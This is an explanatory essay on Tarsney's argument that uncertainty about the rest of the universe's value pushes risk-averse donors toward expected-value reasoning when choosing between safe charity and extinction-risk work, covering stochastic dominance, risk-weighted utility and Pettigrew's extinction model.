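# Does uncertainty about the rest of the universe favour funding AI safety and extinction-risk reduction?

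## The choice between safe causes and extinction-risk work

The argument from background uncertainty, which comes from decision theory, concerns how much risk a charitable giver should accept. Nobody knows how much good or bad the universe contains. On this argument, a giver who cares about that total therefore has little reason to turn down a promising grant merely because it will probably fail. Tarsney (2020), in *Exceeding Expectations*, developed the argument at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and applied it to funders' choice between work that reliably helps people now and work that has a small chance of preventing human extinction.

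Suppose a funder can either save 100 lives for certain or lower the probability of human extinction by one in a billion. The first option is a sure-thing grant, which is nearly certain to do a modest amount of good soon, such as funding a well-tested public health programme. The second is a long-shot grant, which has a small probability of securing a very large benefit.

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out. Existential risk also covers catastrophes that people survive but that permanently ruin what humanity could have become, such as a global tyranny that never ends. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, names nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced AI among the sources of existential risk today. AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, so it addresses only the last of these sources. Tarsney states his example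 in terms of existential catastrophe, of which extinction is the simplest case.

### What expected value recommends

The expected value of an option is the sum of its possible values, each multiplied by its probability. The sure-thing grant saves 100 lives with probability 1, so its expected value is 100 lives. The expected value of the long-shot grant is p × a, where p is the one-in-a-billion chance (10⁻⁹) that the grant prevents human extinction and a is the value of humanity's survival.

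If only people now alive counted, the sure thing would be the better grant, since a billionth of roughly eight billion lives is about eight. The case for the long shot therefore depends on future people. The two grants are equally good if survival would add a hundred billion (10¹¹) future lives, which is roughly the number of humans who have lived so far. A funder who expects at least that many people to be born if humanity survives should rate the long shot at least as highly as the sure thing.

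Advocates of extinction-risk work usually have much larger futures in mind. The philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that a technologically mature civilisation could support the equivalent of at least 10⁵² human lives. If a is 10⁵², the long-shot grant has an expected value of 10⁴³ lives, 10⁴¹ times that of the sure thing. If Bostrom's estimate has only a one per cent chance of being right, and the future is worth nothing otherwise, the ratio is still 10³⁹.

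Bostrom made a similar, often-quoted calculation. He gave the 10⁵² figure a one per cent chance of being correct and considered a cut in existential risk of one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. He wrote that this cut is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10²⁰ lives. The arithmetic is wrong. One per cent of 10⁵² is 10⁵⁰, and multiplying that by the cut in risk, 10⁻²⁰, gives 10³⁰. A reader worked this through in a forum post, *help me understand this expected value calculation*, and people who replied agreed that Bostrom had understated his own result by a factor of ten billion. The error does not weaken his case, but it suggests that people have little intuition for numbers of this size, since a published figure can be wrong by ten orders of magnitude and still sound about right.

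### Why careful people still choose the 100 lives

The long shot achieves nothing in all but one of a billion cases, and 100 people then die whom the funder could have saved. Many givers find that decisive. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) report anecdotally that many people who aim to do the most good would fund poverty relief over existential-risk work, even where the latter has the higher expected value. These givers tend to cite risk aversion.

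A risk-averse funder prefers the less spread-out of two gambles with the same expected value. For example, she would rather save 10 lives for certain than take an even chance of saving 20 or none. If her aversion is strong enough, she will give up some expected value to get the certainty. Orthodox decision theory permits this. It tells her to maximize expected utility, where utility is a number attached to each outcome that is higher for better outcomes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* explains, an outcome with twice the welfare need not have twice the utility. If each further life saved adds a little less utility than the one before, she will be risk-averse about lives while still maximizing expected utility.

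Tarsney regards this permissiveness as a gap in the theory. The standard axioms do not even require a rescuer to choose a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives over a 51 per cent chance of saving 10. He thinks a complete theory of choice obviously should require this choice.

A second source of resistance has less to do with temperament. If value has no upper limit, anyone who maximizes expected value must accept what philosophers call fanaticism, the view that for any certain good and any probability, however tiny, some finite prize is large enough that the tiny chance of it is better than the certain good. The standard example is Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward tomorrow. If you doubt him, he promises more, and unless your doubt grows as fast as his promises, you end up handing over the wallet. A grant with a one-in-a-billion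 chance of success can look uncomfortably similar to the stranger's offer.

The usual ways of avoiding fanaticism have drawbacks. A giver can ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but the cut-off is arbitrary, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many small risks that she ignores one at a time can add up to a large one. Or she can put a ceiling on utility, so that further lives eventually count for almost nothing. A ceiling is reasonable for money, which matters less to a person the more she has, but it is much harder to defend for lives, because it implies that saving one stranger matters less if she has already saved two others.

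Some funders refuse to support extinction-risk work because they do not believe the one-in-a-billion estimate, since no trial measures a grant's effect on the probability of extinction. A theory of risk cannot resolve this objection, because it is about the inputs. The argument from background uncertainty takes p as given and concerns whether a risk-averse person may still refuse.

### Background value and stochastic dominance

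Tarsney introduces the background payoff, the part of the result that the present choice does not affect, with the example of a young investor choosing a fund for her retirement account. She ultimately cares about her net worth when she retires, which is the value of the fund plus the value of everything else she will own by then.

For a giver who cares about the whole world, background value is all the value in the world that her grant does not affect. It includes the lives of people and animals in the past, the results of other people's decisions, and any welfare in distant galaxies. Suffering counts as negative, so the total could be far below zero. The unit is the life equivalent (LE), the value of saving one typical happy human life. Her background uncertainty is the probability distribution she assigns to the total. A convenient measure of its spread is the interquartile range (IQR),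 the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If she thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the total is below minus five billion LE and a 25 per cent chance that it is above plus five billion, her IQR is ten billion LE.

The last concept is stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it is at least as likely to reach that level, and for some level it is more likely. Tarsney illustrates this with two tickets on a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails, and each pays nothing otherwise. The Tails ticket does worse if the coin lands heads, but it still dominates, because both tickets have a 50 per cent chance of paying at least $1 and only the Tails ticket can pay $2.

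Taken by themselves, the two grants do not stand in this relation:

| Value the grant must reach | Probability, sure-thing grant | Probability, long-shot grant |
|---|---|---|
| Any level from 1 to 100 lives | 1 | 10⁻⁹ |
| Any level above 100, up to 10⁵² lives | 0 | 10⁻⁹ |

The sure-thing grant does better in the first row and the long shot in the second, so a funder may weight the rows according to her attitude to risk.

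The table omits background value, though. If she cares about total value, she should compare background value plus 100 with background value plus either nothing or 10⁵². When the background might be billions of LE higher or lower, a certain gain of 100 no longer guarantees that the total will reach any particular level. Tarsney proved that if the background is wide enough and has large tails (its density falls no faster than exponentially at the extremes), an option with higher expected value dominates its rival. Pomatto and colleagues' *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) independently showed the same effect with small sums of money. An even chance of winning $12 or losing $10 can dominate refusing the bet if the gambler also carries a suitably shaped background risk with a standard deviation of about $3,500.

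### The argument in four premises

Applied to the funder, the argument runs as follows.

1. She cares about the total value in the world, which is the value her grant produces plus the background value.
2. She is very uncertain about background value: her distribution is wide and has large tails.
3. Background value is independent of the grant. Neither her choice nor its success or failure would tell her anything about the rest of the total.
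4. Nobody should choose a stochastically dominated option.

If the long-shot grant has the higher expected value, and a donor's uncertainty about the rest of the universe is wide enough for that grant to stochastically dominate the safe one, she should choose it, however averse she is to risk in the total amount of value.

The fourth premise is the main normative one, and it is hard to reject. Suppose the Tails ticket paid its $2 on heads instead. Its odds would be the same, but it would now pay $2 whenever the Heads ticket pays $1. Someone who cares only about the money and the odds cannot object to this switch, so she had no good reason to prefer the Heads ticket before it. The premise also holds in rival theories of rational choice, including Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which is designed to allow for risk aversion. Tarsney proposes a stronger principle, that any option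 that isn't dominated is permissible. A funder who rejects that principle still faces the argument, which needs only the fourth premise.

The argument also does not imply fanaticism. For any given sure-thing grant and background uncertainty, there is a probability below which a long shot does not dominate, however large its prize. Tarsney considers a grant that cuts the risk of catastrophe by only 10⁻³⁰. With 10⁵² lives at stake, its expected value is still 10²² lives, but the background uncertainty would have to be vastly wider for the grant to dominate, and he finds it more plausible that a funder may decline it. A risk-averse funder therefore has less freedom to decline long shots than orthodox theory allows, but more than strict expected-value maximization would allow.

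### What the funder has to settle

The choice between saving 100 lives and making the one-in-a-billion grant is close. Tarsney estimates that the grant is likely to dominate if the IQR of the funder's background uncertainty is well above 10¹¹ LE, a spread he calls quite plausible, though perhaps not indisputable. But the minimum he is prepared to defend is only about 10⁹ LE. At that IQR, the threshold for p is around one in ten million, a hundred times higher than the grant's one in a billion, so saving the 100 people is consistent with the argument. The funder therefore needs to estimate her uncertainty to within a few powers of ten before she can tell whether the grant dominates.

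A donor also has to ask which kind of risk she wants to avoid. Greaves and colleagues argue that the usual reason for preferring poverty relief makes sense only as aversion to risk in the difference the donor herself makes, not in how good the world turns out to be. Someone who wants above all to be sure that her own money helped somebody does not accept the first premise as it stands. Background uncertainty gives her no reason to change her mind, though she may find on reflection that being sure of her own impact was not what she meant by doing good.

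The third premise, independence, deserves suspicion, though it is easy to accept because it sounds technical. It fails if the facts that would make distant galaxies rich in value would also make humanity's survival likelier or more valuable, because the grant's payoff would then be correlated with the background value.

Finally, background uncertainty can make the long shot dominate the sure-thing grant only if the long shot has the higher expected value to begin with. Bostrom's 10⁵² doesn't settle that comparison, because it is one estimate of one input. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* is part of a series of studies meant to test, among other things, whether maximizing expected value robustly puts existential-risk work ahead of every other cause. For a particular grant, the comparison also depends on how far the money lowers the risk, whether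 it might raise it instead, and how many lives the same sum would save if it went to a safe cause.

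## Why background uncertainty pushes risk-averse givers toward expected value

A risk-averse giver who takes background value into account will act more like someone who maximizes expected value, for two reasons. The background is large, which matters even if she knows its exact size, and she is uncertain about its size. These reasons are easy to confuse because both start from the thought that one grant is tiny compared with the world, but only uncertainty can support the argument for long-shot grants.

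### A large background straightens the utility curve

An expected-utility maximizer who is risk-averse about lives has a utility curve that bends, but any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. If B is background value, x is the value a grant adds and u is her utility function, then for small x

u(B + x) ≈ u(B) + u′(B)x,

where u′(B) is the slope of the curve at B. Nothing she chooses affects u(B), and the slope multiplies every possible x by the same number. Ranking grants by expected utility therefore gives almost the same order as ranking them by expected lives saved.

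Suppose a risk-averse giver's utility is the logarithm of total value. If the background were only 100 LE, she would rather save 100 lives for certain than take an even chance of saving 201 or none. If she knows the background is ten billion LE, she takes the gamble. Her utility function is still concave, but the second hundred lives now add only one part in a hundred million less utility than the first hundred.

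This is an old result in economics. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) traces it to Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt, who showed that an expected-utility maximizer with a smooth utility function accepts any favourable bet once the stakes are small enough. The paper also cites a calculation by Matthew Rabin that shows how sharply the utility function would have to bend for someone to refuse small favourable bets. Suppose someone turns down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100 at every level of wealth below $300,000. If she has less than $290,000, she would also have to turn down an even chance of winning $12 million or losing $2,000.

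Straightening the utility function moves a risk-averse giver towards expected value when the choice is between two public health programmes, with a few hundred or a few thousand lives at stake. It does much less for the one-in-a-billion grant, because the possible gain of 10⁵² lives is far larger than the background. With logarithmic utility and a known background of ten billion LE, the grant is still better than saving 100 lives, but only by a factor of about ten, compared with 10⁴¹ under expected value. If the known background is one billion LE, saving the 100 people is very slightly better.

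A large background does not reduce every kind of risk aversion. A giver with the utility function u(x) = −e^(−x/c), where c is a positive constant, is equally risk-averse at every value of x, so she makes the same choice whether the known background is zero or a trillion. A giver may also be risk-averse because she puts extra weight on an option's worse outcomes, as Buchak's theory allows. Her utility curve may then already be straight, in which case a large background changes nothing.

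A known background also never creates stochastic dominance, because it shifts every outcome of both options by the same amount. For the same reason, the centre Tarsney chooses for a background distribution doesn't affect which options dominate, but the distribution's width and tails do.

### The Basic Gamble

Tarsney's main example is a choice between doing nothing and the Basic Gamble, which is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death. The gamble has an expected value of half a life saved, but a cautious person can easily refuse it. Without background uncertainty, neither option dominates, because the gamble gives a better chance of saving two lives while doing nothing gives a better chance of avoiding a death.

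Now let β be the probability density of background value, a curve that is high over likely totals and low over unlikely ones. If she does nothing, β describes the total. If she accepts the gamble, she replaces β with two copies of itself, each half as high. One copy moves two units to the right, for the case in which two people live, and the other moves one unit to the left, for the case in which one person dies. The sum of the copies is the new distribution of total value:

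β_G(x) = ½β(x − 2) + ½β(x + 1).

The gamble dominates if, for every level x, it increases the chance that the total reaches x. It lifts the total to x or above if the background, B, is below x by at most two units and the gamble succeeds. Because the background is independent of the gamble, the probabilities multiply, and the chance of a lift is ½Pr(x − 2 ≤ B < x). The gamble drops the total below x if it fails when B is at x or less than one unit above it, which has probability ½Pr(x ≤ B < x + 1). The gamble therefore dominates if a lift is more likely than a drop at every x.

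The table gives both chances for a Laplace distribution centred at 0, which looks like two exponential curves back to back. Its scale is 10 LE, meaning that its density falls by a factor of e, about 2.7, with every 10 LE away from the centre.

| Level of total value (LE) | Chance that the gamble lifts the total to this level | Chance that it drops the total below this level |
|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0.226% | 0.131% |
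| 0 | 4.53% | 2.38% |
| +30 | 0.276% | 0.118% |

A lift is likelier than a drop in every row, and at every level between and beyond those shown. A lift happens if the background falls within an interval two units wide, while the interval for a drop is only one unit wide. Above the centre, the density is also higher on the side where lifts happen, so a lift is always likelier there. Below the centre, the density rises with x, which favours drops, but it would have to rise steeply to cancel the advantage of the wider interval. Tarsney shows that the gamble is sure to dominate if β never changes by more than a factor of two within three units.

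When the background distribution is wide, its density is nearly constant over a range of a few lives, so adding v lives raises the chance that the total reaches x by about β(x) × v, where β(x) is the density at x. The gamble therefore raises that chance by roughly β(x) × (½ × 2 − ½ × 1), which is the density times the gamble's expected value, even though we never assumed that expected value mattered. The approximation fails when the prize is much larger than the spread of the background, because the chance of reaching x cannot exceed one. Very small probabilities of enormous prizes therefore get weaker support, a limit that Tarsney makes precise in his Necessity Theorem.

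The tails matter because dominance requires a lift to be likelier than a drop at every level, including very improbable ones. In the left tail of a Laplace distribution, the density shrinks at a constant proportional rate. In a normal distribution that rate keeps increasing, so far enough below the average a drop becomes likelier than a lift and dominance fails. If the background is normal with a standard deviation of 1,000 LE, the Basic Gamble fails only at levels more than about 480 standard deviations below the average, which have a total probability of less than one in 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. A giver could refuse the gamble against that background only if her choice depended on outcomes this improbable. Large tails are needed to rule out refusal under every possible attitude to risk, but much smaller tails are enough for most people's attitudes.

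### The Sufficiency Theorem

Tarsney's Sufficiency Theorem extends the reasoning to any two options with finitely many outcomes. For options O and P, let Δ(x) be the probability that O alone yields at least x, minus the probability that P alone does. Let Δ⁺ be Δ where it is positive and zero elsewhere, and let Δ⁻ be the size of Δ where it is negative and zero elsewhere. The area under Δ⁺ is the upside of choosing O over P, the area under Δ⁻ is the downside, and the difference between them is O's advantage in expected value. Finally, let r be the largest factor by which β changes between two levels that are no further apart than the best and worst outcomes on offer. Then

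if ∫Δ⁺(x)dx ÷ ∫Δ⁻(x)dx > r, O stochastically dominates P.

In words, O dominates if the ratio of its upside to its downside is greater than the largest factor by which the background density changes over the range at stake. For the Basic Gamble, the upside is ½ × 2 = 1 and the downside is ½ × 1 = ½. Their ratio is 2 and the range is three units, so the condition is again that β never changes by more than a factor of two within three units.

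If β has large tails, r is finite and shrinks toward 1 fairly quickly as the distribution gets wider. Any given advantage in expected value is therefore enough if the distribution is wide enough. When the IQR is ten times the range at stake, r is about 1.15 for a Laplace distribution and 1.22 for a Cauchy distribution, which has much heavier tails. In either case, an upside a quarter larger than the downside is enough.

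Tarsney also calculates how much a person's risk aversion can affect her choice when her background uncertainty is far smaller than anyone's uncertainty about the universe. He assumes this background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution with a 95 per cent interval from −500 to +500 LE. The gamble still causes one death with probability ½, but it now saves two lives with probability p and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is positive if p is above 0.25, and it dominates doing nothing if p is above about 0.25226. By the same method, doing nothing dominates if p is below about 0.248. Her attitude to risk can therefore affect the choice only if p is between these two thresholds, which are less than half a percentage point apart.

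Heavier tails do not narrow the band further. With a Cauchy background that has the same 95 per cent interval, the gamble needs a p of about 0.2597. More of a Cauchy distribution sits close to its centre, so its IQR in this example is only a third of the Laplace one and its density changes faster at its steepest point. Once the tails are heavy enough, a giver's freedom depends mainly on how wide the background is compared with the stakes. Raising the prize from two lives to 2,000 gives her much more freedom, because the gamble then needs twelve times the probability expected value alone requires.

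### What the economists proved

In *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz proved that for any gambles X and Y with finite expected values, if X has the higher expected value, there is an independent background risk Z such that X + Z stochastically dominates Y + Z. The converse holds when Z has a finite expected value, so a background risk with a finite expected value can't make the option with the lower expected value dominant.

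Their Z must have thick tails, but they can build it mostly from normal noise and give the thick-tailed component as little weight as they like. In their example of an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10, the normal part has 99 per cent of the weight. They also show that adding more independent noise never undoes dominance, so a giver doesn't need to model the whole universe. If one part of her background uncertainty is enough to make a grant dominant, she can ignore any other part that is independent of both that part and the grant.

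What Pomatto and colleagues prove, though, is that a suitable background exists. They tailor Z to the two gambles, so the theorem alone cannot tell a funder whether her own uncertainty will do. Mu and colleagues start from a given background W and identify bets that everyone who respects stochastic dominance must accept. For any bounded gamble X with positive expected value, they prove that accepting dominates refusing if

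R(X) ≤ S(W).

R(X) is the riskiness of the gamble, a measure that the economists Robert Aumann and Roberto Serrano introduced in 2008. It is the number R for which a giver with the utility function −e^(−x/R) is indifferent between accepting and refusing the gamble, which means that the average of e^(−X/R) equals 1. S(W) is the exponential size of the background, which is one divided by the highest proportional rate at which its density rises as value increases. For a Laplace distribution, S(W) is the scale. The theorem requires a heavy left tail, meaning that S(W) is above zero. Logistic and Laplace distributions meet this condition, but the normal distribution does not.

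The right tail can be arbitrarily thin. Mu and colleagues can also drop the requirement of a heavy left tail for people whose wealth cannot fall below some floor, for instance because they can declare bankruptcy. A normally distributed background is enough for them. Total value has no obvious floor, so the result still requires a heavy left tail for a giver who cares about total value.

For the Basic Gamble, R is about 2.08. Everyone who respects dominance must therefore accept the gamble if the background is a Laplace distribution with a scale of 2.08 LE (an IQR of about 2.9 LE). The Sufficiency Theorem would have required a scale of 4.3 LE.

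The gap is far wider for the funder's two grants. Choosing the one-in-a-billion grant over the 100 lives means almost certainly losing 100 lives for a one-in-a-billion chance of gaining 10⁵². The riskiness of this gamble is about 100 ÷ 10⁻⁹, or 10¹¹, and the size of the possible gain hardly affects that figure. A Laplace background with a scale of 10¹¹ LE is therefore enough for the one-in-a-billion grant to dominate, whereas the Sufficiency Theorem would require a scale of around 10⁵⁰. Tarsney reaches a figure close to 10¹¹ by a separate calculation, so the case for this grant doesn't depend on his general theorem.

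Mu and colleagues focus mainly on money, where the background uncertainty required is surprisingly ordinary. The table shows how large the standard deviation of a person's other wealth must be before she has to accept an even chance of the gain or the loss.

| Gain / loss | Laplace background | Logistic background | Normal background, average wealth $100,000, floor at $0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 / $10 | $156 | $200 | $3,319 |
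| $110 / $100 | $1,557 | $1,997 | $10,498 |
| $550 / $500 | $7,785 | $9,984 | $23,526 |

The value of $100,000 invested in an American share index fund has a standard deviation of about $15,000 over a year. Yet Mu and colleagues cite a survey of a US bank's clients, with median wealth above $10 million, in which 71 per cent rejected a hypothetical bet with an even chance of winning $550 or losing $500. They conclude that, at plausible levels of background risk, no theory can describe people who are averse to small risks, respect stochastic dominance and take their background risk into account. Since few people want to give up dominance, the most likely explanation is narrow framing, the habit of judging each gamble by itself.

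The survey is evidence of how people choose, but it doesn't show whether they choose well. Narrow framing is hard to defend for an investor, because she spends from her total wealth regardless of which bet the money came from. A donor who looks only at what her own grant achieves may be making the same mistake, or she may care about something other than the total amount of good.

### Why should distant galaxies matter?

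Tarsney raises an obvious objection to his own argument. If he is right, whether someone must take a risk with other people's lives can depend on her uncertainty about beings in galaxies she will never observe or affect. It seems strange that this uncertainty should determine what she ought to do, since those beings' welfare makes no difference to what her choice does here.

Tarsney answers with a story about Methuselah, the only sentient being who will ever exist. Methuselah makes one choice in his life, between a guaranteed 100 years of happy life and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of 1,500 happy years and a 90 per cent chance of nothing. The gamble has the higher expected value, 150 years against 100, but Tarsney finds it obvious that Methuselah may choose either.

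Now suppose he also has a magic box. After he chooses, the box will draw a number from a Laplace distribution with a centre of zero and a scale of 10,000, and he will get that many extra years, happy if the number is positive and unhappy if it is negative. If his choice brings 1,500 years and the box brings −2,000, he lives 500 unhappy years. The gamble now dominates the other option, even though the box doesn't change what either option adds to his life.

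Methuselah's reason for playing safe was that it guaranteed him at least 100 happy years. With the box in the room, that guarantee is gone, and the safe option gives him only a 50 per cent chance of at least 100 happy years in total, while the gamble gives him about 50.2 per cent. The gamble also gives him a better chance of reaching every other total he might care about, so although its advantage is small, the safe option no longer has any advantage over it.

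Tarsney then replaces Methuselah with Alice, a utilitarian who faces the same numbers. The years now belong to other people, and her uncertainty about welfare in the rest of the universe takes the place of the box. A utilitarian does not care whose years they are, so if Methuselah must take the gamble, Alice must too.

The story answers the charge of irrelevance, because the box removes Methuselah's reason for playing safe even though it is as causally isolated from his choice as any galaxy. But the example is persuasive partly because Methuselah will experience the total himself, and no one experiences the sum of 100 rescued lives and the welfare of a distant galaxy. This makes no difference for Alice, who already cares about the sum. A donor who doubts that such sums matter gets no reason from the story to start caring about them. The reply therefore defends the step from caring about totals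 to accepting the gamble, but it doesn't support the first premise.

The case is more awkward if Methuselah opens the box before he chooses. Suppose he is so cautious that he would take the certain 100 years whatever number he found. Once he knows the number, dominance no longer rules out that choice. Yet while the box is shut he must take the gamble, even though he can foresee that he would choose the 100 years after opening it. Likewise, a funder might know that she would choose the sure-thing grant whatever total an all-knowing astronomer reported to her. She can fairly ask why she should have to do the opposite because she lacks the report.

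Most expected-utility maximizers cannot be in this position. If a giver has finite expected utilities and would refuse the gamble at every known level of background value, she must also refuse it when she is uncertain about the level. But dominance rules out refusing it under that uncertainty, so there must be some levels at which she would accept. The exceptions are givers with utility functions such as −e^(−x/c) with a small c. When the background is wide and has large tails, such a giver's expected utility is minus infinity whichever option she takes, so it gives her no reason to refuse.

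The puzzle does arise for theories like Buchak's, which satisfy dominance but can also recommend the certain 100 years at every known level. Those theories already allow a rational person to turn down free information, because what she learns could lead her to a choice that she now thinks is worse. The puzzle therefore counts against them at least as much as against Tarsney. Still, a funder who holds such a theory has an objection that is better than the one about galaxies and that Methuselah's box does not answer.

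### From a general decision theory to a narrower claim

Tarsney's early drafts aimed to do more than advise donors. In the September 2019 draft, he hoped that stochastic dominance might provide "a more attractive general theory of rational choice under uncertainty". In the August 2020 draft, he again argued for treating every undominated option as permissible. He called this view "radically revisionary" and knew of only one earlier advocate, the economist Charles Manski.

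Stochastic dominance was attractive partly because it can still rank some options that expected value cannot. For example, one option might offer a 1 per cent chance of an infinite reward and another a 10 per cent chance of the same reward, with both otherwise paying the same modest amount. Both have infinite expected value, so a strict expected-value maximizer has no reason to prefer either, but the second stochastically dominates the first.

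Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, thought it absurd to replace expected value altogether, and suspected that academic incentives to make eye-popping claims had played a part. He proposed keeping dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. His criticism has some force, because without background uncertainty, Tarsney's rule permits a rescuer to prefer a 51 per cent chance of saving 10 people to a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000. It seems odd that only her uncertainty about the rest of the world should make this wrong. But Sempere is objecting to the claim that dominance is the only requirement of rational choice, and the funder's argument does not rely on that claim.

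The journal *Noûs* accepted the later version, which is listed on Christian Tarsney's University of Toronto page as *Expected Value, to a Point: Moral Decision-Making under Background Uncertainty*. The central result is the same, but Tarsney now uses it to argue for maximizing expected value in ordinary moral choices, while allowing exceptions in cases like Pascal's Mugging.

He also stresses that orthodox decision theorists need to change little to accept the result, since it is compatible with the view that a moral agent must maximize expected utility, where utility may be any increasing function of moral value. In 2020 he offered much the same idea as a modest alternative to his own conclusion, calling it a friendly "add-on" to the standard theory. A funder whose utility is a nonlinear function of moral value can therefore accept the whole argument. But she cannot also hold that everyone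 must always maximize expected value itself, because the argument permits refusing a long shot whose probability is small enough.

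## Which kinds of risk aversion the argument reaches

A funder could reject the one-in-a-billion grant as too risky for several reasons, and background uncertainty counters only some of them. The table lists four common ones.

| Her objection to the long shot | Name of the attitude | Does background uncertainty move her? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra lives count for less when the world already contains a lot of value | Concave or bounded utility | Yes, if the long shot dominates |
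| The worst ways the world could turn out deserve extra weight | Risk-weighted expected utility (REU) | Yes, if the long shot dominates |
| Her own money will probably achieve nothing | Difference-making risk aversion | No |
| Nobody knows the real probability of success | Ambiguity aversion | Only if the long shot dominates on every probability she takes seriously |

Concave utility and risk-weighted expected utility (REU) can both express world-level risk aversion, which concerns how good the whole world turns out to be. Difference-making risk aversion concerns how much good the agent's own action does, so background value doesn't enter the calculation.

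### Utility with a ceiling

Some funders cap utility to avoid Pascal's Mugging. Suppose a funder's utility for a total value of x is x ÷ (10¹⁰ + |x|), which rises towards 1 for very good worlds and falls towards −1 for very bad ones. If she knows background value is zero, saving 100 lives adds 10⁻⁸ to her expected utility. Even 10⁵² lives cannot take her utility above 1, so the long shot adds only 10⁻⁹ and she chooses to save the 100 lives.

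Now suppose her background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution centred at zero with a scale of 10¹² LE. The total is then probably far from zero, where her utility curve is almost flat, so the safe grant's 100 extra lives add only about 10⁻¹⁰ to her expected utility. The long shot still adds 10⁻⁹, about ten times as much, even though the ceiling on her utility has not changed.

The result holds for any utility curve that always rises. An option's expected utility is found by multiplying the chance that the total reaches each level by how much utility rises at that level, then adding up the results. A dominant option has the higher expected utility because it is at least as likely to reach every level and more likely to reach some. The ceiling matters only when the long shot does not dominate, as with Tarsney's 10⁻³⁰ grant, which she may still refuse.

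### Extra weight on bad outcomes

To calculate an option's REU in Buchak's theory, list its outcomes from worst (x₁) to best (xₙ). Start with the utility of the worst outcome, then add each step up, weighted according to the chance of getting at least that far:

REU = u(x₁) + Σ r(Pr(at least xₖ)) × [u(xₖ) − u(xₖ₋₁)], summing from k = 2 to n.

The risk function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 0.25.

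Richard Pettigrew's *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022) illustrates this with Sheila, a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. She must choose between a reserve where she will certainly see 49 new species and one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Expected utility favours the second reserve, 50 to 49. Under REU the second reserve is worth 100 × r(½), so if r(p) = p^k she should choose the first whenever k is above about 1.03.

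A curved utility function could also explain Sheila's choice, but not the Allais paradox, which *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (Mogensen 2024) uses to introduce the theory. People tend to prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But they also tend to prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, an expected-utility maximizer makes the first choice only if $5 million has less than 1.1 times the utility of $1 million, and the second only if it has more. With r(p) = p², the theory allows both choices if $5 million has between 1.21 and 2.99 times the utility of $1 million.

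REU respects stochastic dominance because r turns a better chance of reaching any level into a larger weight.

REU is also a weaker defence of the safe grant than it first appears, even without any background. If utility is linear in lives and r(p) = p², the long shot is still worth 10⁻¹⁸ × 10⁵² = 10³⁴ lives. More generally, if r(p) = pᵏ, saving 100 people for certain is the better choice only when k is above about 5.6. A funder that cautious would value an even chance of saving 100 people no more than saving about two for certain.

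A small chance that the grant backfires matters much more. Suppose the grant also has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. Success is a thousand times more likely than this disaster. But if k is 1.5 and the funder looks at the grant alone, the disaster gets a weight of 1.5 × 10⁻¹² and success gets about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, so she should not make the grant.

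### Could a risk-averse person favour extinction?

Pettigrew applies REU to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are securing a long future for humanity and improving that future. He argues that survival is a gamble, because a long future could contain enormous suffering as well as enormous happiness. He models four possible futures and measures their value in years of extremely happy human life.

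| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10¹¹ | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can do nothing or give to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other three futures become more likely in proportion to their current probabilities. The Quiet End Foundation, which seeks a painless end to humanity, raises the probability of extinction by the same amount.

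The Happy Future Fund is best by expected value, and a donation to it is worth about a billion happy years. The long happy future contributes 10¹⁴ to the expected value of the world, and the miserable one subtracts only 10¹². With k = 1.5, however, the happy future contributes about 3 × 10¹¹ to the REU of the world, and the miserable one subtracts 1.5 × 10¹². The donation makes both futures likelier in the same proportion, so it now lowers the REU by about nine million happy years. A donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by about as much.

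Pettigrew expects many readers to treat this as a reason to reject longtermists' view of value or their consequentialism. He doesn't tell anyone to act on it, and he says he does not know what the overall conclusion should be.

In his tests, the result holds under any change in the probability of extinction, including to Toby Ord's estimate of one in six. It fails at k = 1.5 if art, knowledge and other goods make the long happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, although at k = 1.6 the factor must be about eight. It also quickly fails at k = 1.5 if both charities spend some of their money on making the surviving futures better.

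The probability of the miserable future matters just as much. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund is best again if that probability is three in a hundred million rather than ten. Nobody can estimate such a probability to within a factor of three, so a moderately risk-averse funder can learn little from the model about whether the Happy Future Fund is her best option.

It does show that world-level risk aversion is a poor reason for choosing near-term causes. Pettigrew compares the donation with saving 100 young children, which he values at about 7,000 life years. With the miserable future in the model, saving the children is far better than giving to the Happy Future Fund but far worse than giving to the Quiet End Foundation. If we remove the miserable future and give its probability to the mediocre one, giving to the Happy Future Fund is worth about six million happy years, far more than saving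 the children. Saving the children therefore comes second in both versions.

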